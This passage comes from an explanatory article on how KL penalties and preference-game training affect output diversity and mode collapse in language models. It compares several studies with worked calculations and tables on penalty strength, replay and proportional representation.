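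The papers also use different baselines. Those that credit the penalty with preserving diversity compare the trained policy with what training would produce without a penalty, while those that blame it for lost diversity use the reference, the population, or an even spread over good answers as the baseline. In the 80/20 example with an even reference, the trained policy gives the majority's preferred answer 99.9999 percent of the time. That is slightly more diverse than the 100 percent that no penalty would give, but far less diverse than the population's 80 percent or the reference's 50 percent.

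GX-Chen and colleagues identify two ways the optimal policy can become concentrated. If two responses are equally likely under the reference but their rewards differ by 0.1, a penalty strength of 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. If the rewards are equal, the two responses keep their odds from the reference, just as tied phrasings do in the preference game. A correct but unusual solution that is 15 times less likely than the usual one under the reference therefore stays 15 times less likely at every penalty strength.

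*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to the direction of the divergence. It argues that the usual form, KL(π, μ), favors the first good solution that training finds, and it proposes a method based on the forward direction. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, showing that a penalty in either direction can produce a varied or a concentrated optimum, depending mainly on the penalty's strength, the rewards and the reference policy.

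Their own remedy changes the reward. Among responses above a chosen quality threshold, it adds a bonus to those with low probability under the reference, just large enough to cancel the difference in the cross-entropy term. Only the entropy term then affects how probability is spread among the good responses, so the optimal policy gives them equal probability. The reference keeps its full influence below the threshold, which protects against gibberish.

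### When training loses more than the optimum does

The optimal policy explains only part of the collapse, because ordinary gradient training can favor one of two equally good responses. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze gradient ascent on the expected reward, where a response's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average). If two responses have the same positive advantage, the more common one's score rises faster.

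If two correct responses start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and an incorrect one starts with 0.5, we calculate that the split between the correct ones goes from 60/40 to about 83/17 by the time training has reduced the incorrect response to 1 percent. The multiplicative update from self-play would keep the split at 60/40, because it does not multiply a response's advantage by its probability. Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure" and that developers must tune it carefully.

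A weak penalty can also favor collapse when the model cannot represent the optimal policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies tasks in which every answer is either correct or incorrect. As the penalty vanishes, the optimal policy approaches the reference restricted to correct answers, which keeps all of the reference's variety among them. But if the model cannot match that target, a small gain in accuracy can outweigh a large loss of variety.

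Dymetman's example has three correct and two incorrect answers. One available policy is correct 93 percent of the time and close to the target, while another is correct 98 percent of the time but gives a single answer 88 percent of the time. By our calculation, training selects the concentrated policy when the penalty strength is below about 0.064. Weakening the penalty can therefore concentrate a restricted model on one answer, whereas the exact optimal policy keeps the same split among correct answers.

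Training can easily remove this variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward ended with a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimal policy, which keeps the starting model's preference for 1, so training must have contributed to the collapse. With the modified reward, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often.

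The remedy helped less clearly on open-ended questions. The version with a forward KL penalty averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.01 for the starting model and about 3.9 for two standard methods. But the starting model scored higher than every trained model on a measure of diversity in meaning.

### What happens as the penalty gets stronger

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested six penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.3, on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, and success as the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. They also tested a method without a penalty that stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. The table compares this replay method with the strongest penalty on two tasks.

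| Task | Method | Diversity | Success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing ingredients for a snack** | Penalty of 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| **Solving algebra problems** | Penalty of 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

Without the KL penalty or replay, diversity fell to zero on both tasks. On the snack task, the starting model already had a diversity of 0.91, so keeping the trained model close to it with the KL penalty preserved a wide range of solutions, and success was slightly higher than with replay. On the algebra problems, the penalty preserved little variety, and the model was much less accurate than with replay.

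A likely reason is that, under the formula for the optimal policy, a penalty of 0.3 can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most e^(1/0.3), or about 28, when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A model that starts out correct 20 percent of the time can reach 88 percent, but one that is correct once in 1,000 attempts can reach only 2.7 percent. A model trained with a strong penalty can therefore perform well only if the reference model is already fairly good at the task, and the penalty helps diversity only if the reference model's outputs are varied.

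These experiments also show why a developer cannot choose a penalty strength based on diversity alone. On the graph-coloring task, none of the six strengths matched replay's combination of diversity and success. However, replay can preserve only solutions that the model has already found.

### From rewards to preference games

All these experiments used reward-based training or DPO, but some of the results also hold exactly in preference games. Suppose people always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one and are indifferent between two correct or two incorrect answers. Against an opponent who is correct with probability c, a correct answer wins with probability 1 − c/2 and an incorrect one with probability (1 − c)/2, so being correct raises the probability of winning by one half whatever the opponent does.

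The preference game at strength τ therefore has the same optimal policy as reward-based training at strength 2τ. The strongest penalty in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiment corresponds to τ = 0.15 in the game. The advantages in self-play are also exactly half those under the reward, so replacing the reward with a game would not prevent ordinary gradient training from collapsing toward the more common of two correct answers.

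The correspondence ends when preferences form a cycle, because no fixed reward reproduces the pressure that a cycle creates against settling on one response.

Separate weights would work in a preference game too. The fixed-point equation becomes

π(y) ∝ μ(y)^(β/α) exp(P(y beats π)/α)

In the earlier symmetric cycle with a reference of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the ordinary penalty at τ = 0.1 gave the policy (0.633, 0.067, 0.300). If β is zero, the policy is equal thirds at every α, the same as the unpenalized equilibrium, so the cross-entropy term caused the whole distortion. This follows from the equation, but we found no experiment that trains a language model on a preference game with separate weights α and β.

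### What each source offers a user

Equilibrium mixing protects a model from being beaten by a rival response, which matters most to a developer whose model competes for people's votes. A traveler who asks once which city to visit gets one city, drawn from a mix that makes the model hard to beat, and has no particular reason to value the randomization.

The KL penalty preserves what the model could do before preference training. This may be the more useful kind of variety for someone who wants several drafts of a story or many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer. The equilibrium alone would discard an approach that loses most comparisons, even if it is the only one that solves an unusual problem. But the penalty also preserves the reference model's flaws, and it cannot add a perspective that the reference model almost never expresses.

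Neither the KL penalty nor a mixed equilibrium guarantees that a view held by 20 percent of people appears in 20 percent of answers. Slocum and colleagues write that game-based methods give proportional representation "under some conditions". The nearly balanced three-type population is one such case, but equilibrium weights generally depend on the margins between rival responses. The KL penalty can imitate proportional representation in the preference game only over a limited range, as the following calculation shows for two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy.

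| Share who prefer the favorite | No penalty | Game at τ = 0.1 | Game at τ = 0.25 | Reward-based training at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 100% | 73% | 60% | 60% |
| **80%** | 100% | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| **95%** | 100% | 99% | 86% | 95% |

A penalty strength of 0.25 works well in the game when opinion is closely divided, but it gives small minorities too much weight. No single strength reproduces every split, because the equilibrium odds depend on the margin rather than on the population's odds. When preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, a log-odds payoff with an entropy weight of 1 and no cross-entropy term makes the equilibrium match the target distribution exactly. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Shi and colleagues, which covers games without a penalty. But dropping the cross-entropy term removes the protection against gibberish that the reference provides.

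Matching raters' preferences in exact proportion may not be desirable anyway. In the comparison data that Slocum and colleagues used for their main experiments, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. A model that reproduced it would give some users inferior answers that raters had chosen by mistake, even if no group of people preferred those answers.
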